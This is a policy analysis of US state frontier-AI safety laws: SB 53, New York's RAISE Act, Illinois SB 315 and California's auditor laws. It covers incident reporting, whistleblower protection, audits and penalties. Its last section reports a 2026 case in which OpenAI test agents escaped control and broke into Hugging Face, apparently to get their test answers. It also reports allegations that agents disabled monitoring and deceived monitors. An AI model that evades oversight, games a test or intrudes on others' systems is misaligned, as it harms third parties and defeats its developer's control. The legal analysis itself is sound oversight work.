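Deployment means making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Publishing a model's weights therefore counts, but using a model internally or giving it to outside testers mainly for evaluation does not. A company that trained an extremely capable model and kept it for its own research would never have to publish a transparency report on it.

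Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, the act does not let the attorney general see the full text on request, so the attorney general would have to use general investigative powers or obtain it during a lawsuit.

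The act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. These bans seem to cover blog posts and executives' interviews, since they are not limited to the documents that the act requires. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still break the law.

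Under SB 53, failing to follow a published safety framework and making false statements are separate violations. A company that departs from its framework commits the first even if it openly admits the departure, and it also commits the second if it claims to have followed every step.

### What the state learns in confidence

Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule and tell the office in writing. Because the duty covers "any assessment," a developer that made none would have nothing to summarize. The framework requirement partly addresses this. A developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal-use risk, and a developer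 that commits there to regular assessments must carry them out.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or another public safety agency. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

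- somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

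Only the last of these can apply before anyone suffers harm. Safety engineers learn much of what they know from near misses, but under this definition a thief could copy a leading model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt. SB 1047 would have covered some of these thefts. State officials also decided that a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents fell below SB 53's threshold, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

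The 15-day deadline also doesn't start until the developer discovers the incident, which a company with poor monitoring may do late or never. OpenAI's proposed amendment to the act would address part of this problem. It would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

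Developers submit both kinds of report through a secure portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public can also use the portal to report incidents. The office must review developers' incident reports and may review the public's. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents that aggregates the details and does not identify the companies.

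Confidentiality makes sense for incident reports, which might explain how to repeat an attack, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a developer's public account against its private one. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans, whereas the European Union's AI Act has companies disclose them privately to a government agency, according to a California State Senate press release.

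In Leveson and Thomas's terms, some of this feedback goes to a body that cannot act on it. OES receives the incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use, but it cannot order a developer to do anything. The attorney general can sue but does not automatically receive either document. The act lets OES share incident reports with other state agencies and the federal government. It gives no similar permission for the summaries and requires OES to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The attorney general, who enforces the act, might therefore never see the summaries, which may be the state's best early warning about an unreleased model.

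### Protection for employees who report danger

The attorney general's one independent source of information is the developers' employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Journalists are not among the listed recipients. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act.

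Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company must share the disclosures each quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Courts can order temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

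SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version protected employees generally, as the comparison of successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

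California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for violations of the act. A large developer violates the act when it breaks its own framework, so an engineer outside the safety team who sees it skip a promised test has legal protection for reporting it. "Illusion" is too strong a word for such cases. But Winshell's criticism holds if the danger the engineer sees breaks no rule, perhaps because the framework never mentioned it. A vague framework thus weakens protection for most of the workforce as well as the case against the company.

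### Penalties and who can enforce them

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

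For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The act does not explain how to count violations. If a company uses a model for sixty days without a safeguard that it promised, a court might find one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or sixty, with a maximum of $60 million.

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, though smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements. The attorney general might sue smaller developers under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices and lets courts issue injunctions. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place, so the attorney general may be able to sue large developers this way too, though a judge would have to accept the approach.

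The larger problem is detecting violations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues were more favourable in *Trust but Verify* (2026), describing an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government to verify their claims. But they also said California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

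The enacted text supports ARI's objection. It creates no inspectors, requires no audit, and asks developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators. If the attorney general suspects a violation, the office can compare a developer's framework with its report on a particular model and seek the unredacted originals. But no official has a duty to make that comparison if nobody complains. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local.

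### One model from training to release

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model on 1 March 2027, uses it internally to write code for two months, and releases it to customers on 1 May. SB 53 would require the following:

| Date | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Have a framework on its website and follow it, including its measures for protecting unreleased weights |
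| 1 March, training ends | Carry out any tests or reviews that the framework promises before internal use |
| March and April, internal use | Send OES a summary of any internal-use risk assessment when the next one is due; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| 1 May, release | Publish the transparency report, with its summaries of risk assessments, no later than the release |
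| After 1 May | Continue to report incidents and keep to the framework; publish a new report if it substantially modifies the model |

SB 53 does not let the state prohibit anything at any of these dates. The developer does not have to announce the start or end of training, and it does not need approval before using the model internally or releasing it. If the developer violates its framework, the attorney general can sue for a penalty, but the act itself does not authorize an order to withdraw the model.

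The reporting schedule could delay what the state learns. If the developer sent its last quarterly summary on 28 February, the next would be due at the end of May, so California might learn about the two months of internal use only after customers had the model. The state could learn about some safety incidents sooner. If engineers discovered on 10 April that the model had been deceiving them to avoid monitoring, and this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have until 25 April to report it.

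The public could also learn that a developer has changed its framework only after the affected model is on sale. Suppose a model exceeds one of the framework's thresholds in April, and the developer raises the threshold on 25 April and releases the model on 1 May. The developer would have until 25 May to publish the change and its reasons for it, more than three weeks after the release. The transparency report on 1 May would still have to summarize the risk assessments and their results without misleading readers about them, so an attentive reader might notice that the threshold had changed.

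### Room for federal rules, none for local ones

In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. The act also lets a developer declare that it will comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting instead of California's rules, if OES has designated that document. To qualify, the document must be meant to address catastrophic risk, and its standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.

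This option applies only to the section on incidents. A developer that chose it would still owe California its framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, because those duties are in a different section. The option is available only after OES designates a federal document, and OES must cancel the designation if the document no longer qualifies.

Federal guidance is usually voluntary, but once a developer has opted into this arrangement, failing to meet the designated guidance violates California law. The state could punish a violation but might have trouble detecting one unless federal officials shared the information they received, because the designated document does not have to require any report to California.

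To limit conflict with the federal government, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer or where federal law preempts it. The Supremacy Clause would require the second exception anyway. The severability clause may matter more in practice, because it keeps the remaining duties in force if a court strikes one down.

SB 53 overrides any rule adopted by a California city or county since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could not require them to hire auditors or send incident reports to the mayor. The argument for this clause resembles the one that opponents of state laws make in Congress, that a company should not have to follow a different rule in every place. California did, however, adopt a statewide rule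 in place of local ones.

### What changed from SB 1047

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main size test | Training cost above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer's own framework |
| Internal use | Same ban as for release, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
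| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Order to stop a release | Attorney general could ask a court | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 on almost every row of the table, but it is easier to enforce in one respect. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer fails to produce a required document or breaks a promise, without showing harm or an imminent threat, which SB 1047's main penalty required. SB 53 also drops the training-cost test, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains covered no matter how cheap computing becomes.

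SB 53 also avoids the dispute over open models. It creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes, and it does not require developers that publish their model weights to anticipate every modification others might make. These developers must publish the same report as any other developer that releases a model, and keep any promises about open release in their frameworks.

An earlier version of SB 53 in CalMatters' record would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to assess whether they had substantially complied with their own safety protocols. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days of finishing the audit, and would have been the only person outside the company whose job was to compare its practice with its plan. Legislators removed the audit requirement before they passed the bill.

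## Outside auditors and a dedicated office: New York, Illinois and later California laws

California's SB 53 does not assign anyone to check whether a developer follows its plan. New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, and each addressed part of that gap. New York created an office to supervise frontier developers and made the developers pay for it. Illinois required them to hire an outside auditor. In September 2026, California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires an AI company to hire one.

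### What New York's legislature passed and what became law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally resembled SB 1047 closely. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It would also have let the attorney general sue for an injunction as well as penalties.

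Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often bargain this way, signing a bill as passed on the understanding that the legislature will follow with a "chapter amendment" in the new year. In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53.

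The original start date had already passed by then. It was 19 March, according to an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright that PYMNTS summarized. If that date is right, the first version, with its ban on dangerous releases, would have been in force for eight days before the amendment postponed the act to 1 January 2027.

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size test | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million |
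| Release of a model | Forbidden at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; the developer publishes a report no later than release |
| Full text of the safety plan | Attorney general could see it on request | No express right for the state to see it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, for a narrower set of incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
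| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Hochul was right that the June bill wasn't specific enough, because a developer could not have known how much risk was "unreasonable" until a court decided. But the amendment removed the limit and left each developer to set its own, instead of replacing it with a more specific one.

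Two smaller changes also narrowed the act. The June bill covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act covers a model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, so a capable distilled model can fall outside it. The June bill also treated the theft of model weights as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The amended act instead uses California's four categories of incident, under which a theft counts only if someone is hurt.

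### An office with its own budget

Under New York's act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, will receive reports in place of the attorney general. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* presents this choice as part of the effort to align the act with California's, but the office will have several powers that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks.

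New York's department will divide the whole cost of running the office among the large frontier developers, so the office need not compete with schools and hospitals for state money to hire staff. Each of these developers must also file a disclosure statement that names its owners and three people who will answer the office's questions. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement.

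This requirement is less strict than a licence. A company meets it by filling in a form and paying its share, and the act gives the office no ground to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without a filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

The office can also write rules. It may consider requiring more reports or publications if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include information after an incident and copies of developers' frameworks. California's legislature would have to pass a new law to require the same things. Because the office's rules must implement the act, which no longer forbids any release, a rule that forbade one would probably fail in court.

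Several of the amended act's details repair weaknesses in SB 53:

- A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten listed matters, whereas California asks how the developer "approaches" them. An attorney general could use the difference against a vague framework.
- The 72 hours for reporting an incident begin when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has happened, even if it hasn't finished investigating.
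- A developer that wants to send its internal-use risk summaries less often than every three months needs the office's agreement.
- The office may pass both incident reports and those summaries to other agencies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who brings the lawsuits.
- A developer that follows a federal incident-reporting standard instead of New York's must still send the office a copy of each report.

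In other respects, New York has fewer means of oversight than California. The amended act does not protect employees who report danger, and it does not authorize the office to inspect a laboratory or test a model. The office will receive more documents than its California counterpart, but companies will still decide most of what those documents contain.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois went further on outside oversight with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. State representative Daniel Didech, who wrote the bill, closely followed the definitions and duties in the California and New York laws. Because the three laws are so similar, OpenAI has endorsed them together as the start of a national standard built by states. The company calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand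 as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

The main addition is that every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill also regulates the auditor's access and the reporting, retention and publication of the results, as summarized in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators had dropped a similar audit requirement from SB 53.

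Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) states that the 72-hour reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, so the attorney general will not depend on another agency to forward them. The act also sets requirements for internal whistleblower reporting and bars cities and counties from regulating AI themselves, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

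### Compliance and adequacy

The law firm Cooley (2026) correctly described the Illinois act as a move away from relying solely on documents that developers write about themselves. But the act's central requirement is that developers follow their own frameworks, so auditors checking compliance largely measure each developer against a standard it wrote.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that testers will spend 40 hours trying to make each new model break into a simulated company network, and that it will add safeguards before release if the model succeeds in more than half its attempts. A new model succeeds in 45 percent of attempts, and the developer releases it without adding safeguards. A compliance auditor would pass the company if the testers spent the 40 hours, the logs support the 45 percent figure, and the right executives approved the release.

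Someone assessing whether the framework is adequate would ask why 40 hours of testing should reveal what criminals might find in six months, whether the simulated network resembled a real one, and why a model whose break-ins succeed almost half the time is safe to sell. The answer to the last question depends partly on how much risk the public should bear. The Illinois legislature has not decided that, and an auditor cannot determine it by checking logs.

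Financial auditing works on the first model. An auditor certifies that a company's accounts follow accounting rules, so a badly run business can still pass its audit. But companies do not write their own accounting rules, whereas an AI developer in Illinois writes most of the standard it is audited against and then hires the auditor.

Compliance audits are still worth having. A published framework shows only what a company has promised to do, and an auditor who reads the test logs can check whether the company did it. The prospect of an audit may also push a company to keep records and run the tests it promised.

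The effect on what companies promise is harder to predict. An auditor cannot verify that safeguards were "appropriate". If the published results must include that limitation, vague frameworks will become embarrassing, but if companies can publish only that they passed, they have a reason to promise less. Much will depend on how Illinois applies its publication rules.

California came close to legislating for both kinds of assessment. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says an earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write two sets of standards. Minimum standards would have covered whether an AI system met California's legal requirements, and advanced standards whether it substantially exceeded them and reflected emerging best practice. Even the advanced standards would have been a benchmark for good practice, not a condition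 of release. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the two sets of standards.

### California creates a market for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors the agency recognizes as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether an applicant has the technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the company it assesses. That company may pay the IVO market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO on grounds that include misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

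The act does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer might still want an assessment to reassure customers or prepare for a lawsuit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the act's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

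Under SB 813, each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding. It need not report what it found inside a company, so the state will not learn much about any particular model.

AB 1405 covers a wider group, the auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law. A June 2026 version in CalMatters' legislative record would have created a public registry of these auditors by January 2029, barred unregistered people from selling such audits after that, and let the public report misconduct. An earlier committee analysis described limits, tightened by the Assembly privacy committee, on people moving between jobs at auditors and at the companies they audit.

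Illinois has thus created demand for auditors without waiting for California's rules on who qualifies. A developer could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring a firm that California has recognized, if the firm also passes Illinois's independence test.

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom tried to speed them up. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for work on the registry. A governor can hurry an agency in this way, but cannot use an order to impose new duties on developers. For those, Newsom asked the agency to consult experts and report by 16 November on the feasibility of four changes to the law:

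- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers for periodic audits and evaluations;
- having the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO verifying continually that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases in which developers lose control of a model.

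The resulting recommendations went beyond the four requests. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Auditors would then judge companies against public rules instead of the companies' own promises. Regulators would also receive the auditors' unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

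The recommendations would let officials order a developer to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The developer could then ask a court to suspend the order. This power is stronger than anything in SB 1047, which would have made the attorney general go to court first. It is closer to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, though officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

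None of this is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Can anyone do the auditing?

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to be agreeable. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep the laboratories willing to work with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported the remark and a possible remedy from the November recommendations, under which state officials would assign auditors to companies. SB 813's ban on result-based fees addresses the most obvious form of the problem, but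 an auditor may still want to please a company to get next year's contract. There are so few frontier developers that losing one client could mean losing a large part of the auditor's business.

Independent auditing expertise is scarce. Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* warned that enforcement will be weak if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies being regulated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questioned a federal proposal that assumed a new industry of private assessors. It argued that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

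That argument is strong for adequacy assessments, which need people who understand both the models and the weapons or cyberattacks involved. It is weaker for compliance audits. A competent auditor with some technical help can establish whether a promised test took place, and Illinois has allowed eighteen months between the law's signing and the start of the audit duty. A single government team would also have trouble hiring, since the laboratories can outbid any state for staff.

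Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed AB 1405, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Another legislative analysis recorded an objection that coordinating the new responsibilities could make the bill more expensive to implement. The audit fee is unlikely to be the main burden for developers. An audit costing $5 million would be less than 1 percent of annual revenue for any company that Illinois requires to have one. Engineers' time and the security risk of giving outsiders access to unreleased models could be bigger burdens. A small auditing firm with weak defences might be the easiest place to steal a leading laboratory's secrets, which is a good reason for SB 813 to treat poor cybersecurity as a ground for suspension.

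### The bill Utah dropped

A bill of this kind failed in Utah. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, sponsored HB 286. It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow public safety and child protection plans, and would have protected whistleblowers. Its duties were closer to SB 53's than to SB 1047's, and a House committee approved it without a dissenting vote.

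In February the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was categorically opposed to the bill and considered it beyond repair. The legislature adjourned in March without passing it. The letter had no power to preempt anything, so in the STPA handbook's terms it was influence and not control, though the outcome for the bill's supporters was the same as if Congress had forbidden it. The sequence alone doesn't prove that the letter caused the bill to fail, but the bill's unanimous support in a Republican-led committee makes it hard to attribute the failure to its reception in Utah.

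### The enacted laws side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Developer follows its own framework | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, with a yearly outside check | Competent and independent auditors |
| Power to act | Penalties up to $1 million per violation | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | Civil penalties | Suspension of auditors; no new power over developers |
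| Sight | Public reports, confidential summaries, incident reports, whistleblowers | Similar reports, plus ownership details and whatever the office adds by rule; no whistleblower provision | Similar reports and whistleblower channels, plus audits | IVOs' reports on their own methods |
| Speed | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours; audits once a year | No deadlines for developers |
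| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | SB 813 on 1 January 2027; IVO criteria due 1 May 2027 |

Of the duties in the table, only SB 53's bound developers in early December 2026. On 4 September, Wiener, Didech and New York's Alex Bores, who wrote the three state safety laws, had called on the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification, because progress in AI was likely to outrun government, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Illinois's audit requirement would not take effect until almost sixteen months after that call.

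## Incident reports and lawsuits after harm: the OpenAI and Hugging Face case

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to their test. An agent is a model that carries out many steps of a task without instructions in between. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local. California's new reporting system played no visible part in what followed. The state's attorney general instead sued OpenAI four months after the attack, under laws that apply to any business.

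### From intrusion to disclosure

Investigators at Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected with tests of hacking ability.

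Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had informed law enforcement. The FBI would not tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had done so too. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A week later, it said the agents had also broken into accounts elsewhere, including a Modal Labs customer's, according to press reports in the AI Incident Database. On 26 August, OpenAI published a longer account attributing the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

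OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. A small business with poorer monitoring than Hugging Face might not have noticed the intruders. In that case, a reporting deadline that runs from the developer's discovery would not have started.

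### Was it a critical safety incident?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Politico also reported that the attack fell outside the state's disclosure rules. A legal commentary by LawAI said it was "far from clear" whether the attack had to be reported. The act covers four kinds of incident, and the attack comes closer to some than to others.

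The provision on model weights is the easiest to rule out, because the agents targeted another company's data and the public accounts of the attack describe none of the injuries the provision requires.

The provision on loss of control also requires death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its models and another company was harmed, but a break-in that exposes passwords and files does not cause bodily injury.

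The act also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the act associates both kinds of conduct with catastrophe. But nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests losses near the act's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

The more natural reading is that a risk of a billion-dollar loss materializes when the loss occurs. A lawyer for the state could argue for a wider reading, under which a risk can materialize in part, as when a fire that might have destroyed a street burns only one kitchen. In support, the lawyer could point out that the act defines a catastrophic risk by what could happen and requires courts to interpret the act liberally in light of its purposes. But a judge might well hesitate to penalize a company for failing to anticipate the wider reading.

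That leaves deception, the only kind of incident that requires no harm. The model must deceive its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Each condition is open to argument:

- **Deception.** The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but a burglar who climbs through an open window has not deceived the owner. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour, which would help the state if the agents did so in July.
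- **The exception for evaluations.** OpenAI was measuring whether the agents could find and exploit software flaws. It was not testing whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a stranger, so the exception probably does not apply. OpenAI could answer that a hacking test with reduced safeguards invites a model to get round obstacles.
- **Increased risk.** Agents that can break into one company might break into a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI could say that the attack revealed an existing risk without increasing it, though the word "demonstrates" arguably covers evidence that a risk is greater than people had thought.

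In practice the developer answers these questions first, because it decides whether to file a report. Members of the public can also report incidents, and OES may review their reports, but they can report only incidents they know about. Snow could give an opinion on this attack because it was already public.

The public record does not show whether OpenAI sent OES a report anyway. A journalist could not find out with a records request, because such reports are confidential. If OES maintains that the attack was not a critical safety incident, it could leave the industry's best-known loss of control out of its first annual summary in 2027.

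### What a report would have told the state

SB 53 requires only a short incident report, which must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A report on the July attack would probably have added little to OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. If OpenAI discovered the problem that day, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 August, two weeks after the story reached the newspapers.

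Compulsory reporting is more useful when a company would rather say nothing. By mid-November OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, according to IBTimes UK, but Bonta says the company told his office there had been more than 80, so at least 53 were missing from its public count. If those incidents injured nobody, caused no catastrophe and involved no deception of the kind that triggers a report, OpenAI did not have to report them to OES.

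Some of OpenAI's other incidents may fit the definition better than the Hugging Face incident. Bonta notes that the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. That comes closer to deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring, and it involved systems in use rather than a hacking test. A state lawyer would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

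Bommasani and colleagues recommended that a reporting system begin with a short list of harms so that officials could find the important reports. That is a reasonable argument for a narrow definition, but a few dozen reports from one company would not overwhelm an office. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation receives around 100,000 reports a year, most of them about events that hurt nobody, and investigators use them to find faults before they cause a crash.

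The California Legislature used wider language in the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers, where unauthorized access to model weights is a critical safety incident if it injures someone or damages property. If the legislature had added property damage to the provision on loss of control, the state would have had a much better argument that OpenAI had to report the July attack.

The monitoring duty that OpenAI has proposed adding to SB 53 would help a developer discover such an attack before the victim does. The state would still need a wider definition of an incident to learn of the discovery.

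### The same facts in New York and Illinois

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 was in force in July. Pritzker had signed the Illinois act three days before the agents' first recorded action. By comparison, the vetoed SB 1047 would have made a critical failure of a model's controls reportable if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

| Law | Status in July 2026 | Time to report | Would the attack have counted? |
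|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | Not according to state officials; arguable if the agents deceived OpenAI |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The same four kinds of incident, so the same doubt |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably the same, because its definitions closely follow the other two |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 72 hours | Probably yes |

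A developer might therefore not have to report a similar attack in 2027 under any of the three enacted laws, although each requires developers to report critical safety incidents. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not apply if the developer had no duty to report the attack.

If an event did qualify, New York would have an advantage over California because its 72-hour reporting period begins once the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. If OpenAI had such a belief when it made its announcement, the deadline would be no later than 24 July. If Bonta is right that OpenAI missed earlier signs, New York could argue that the company had enough information before Hugging Face called. In California, OpenAI could more easily reply that it had not yet discovered the incident.

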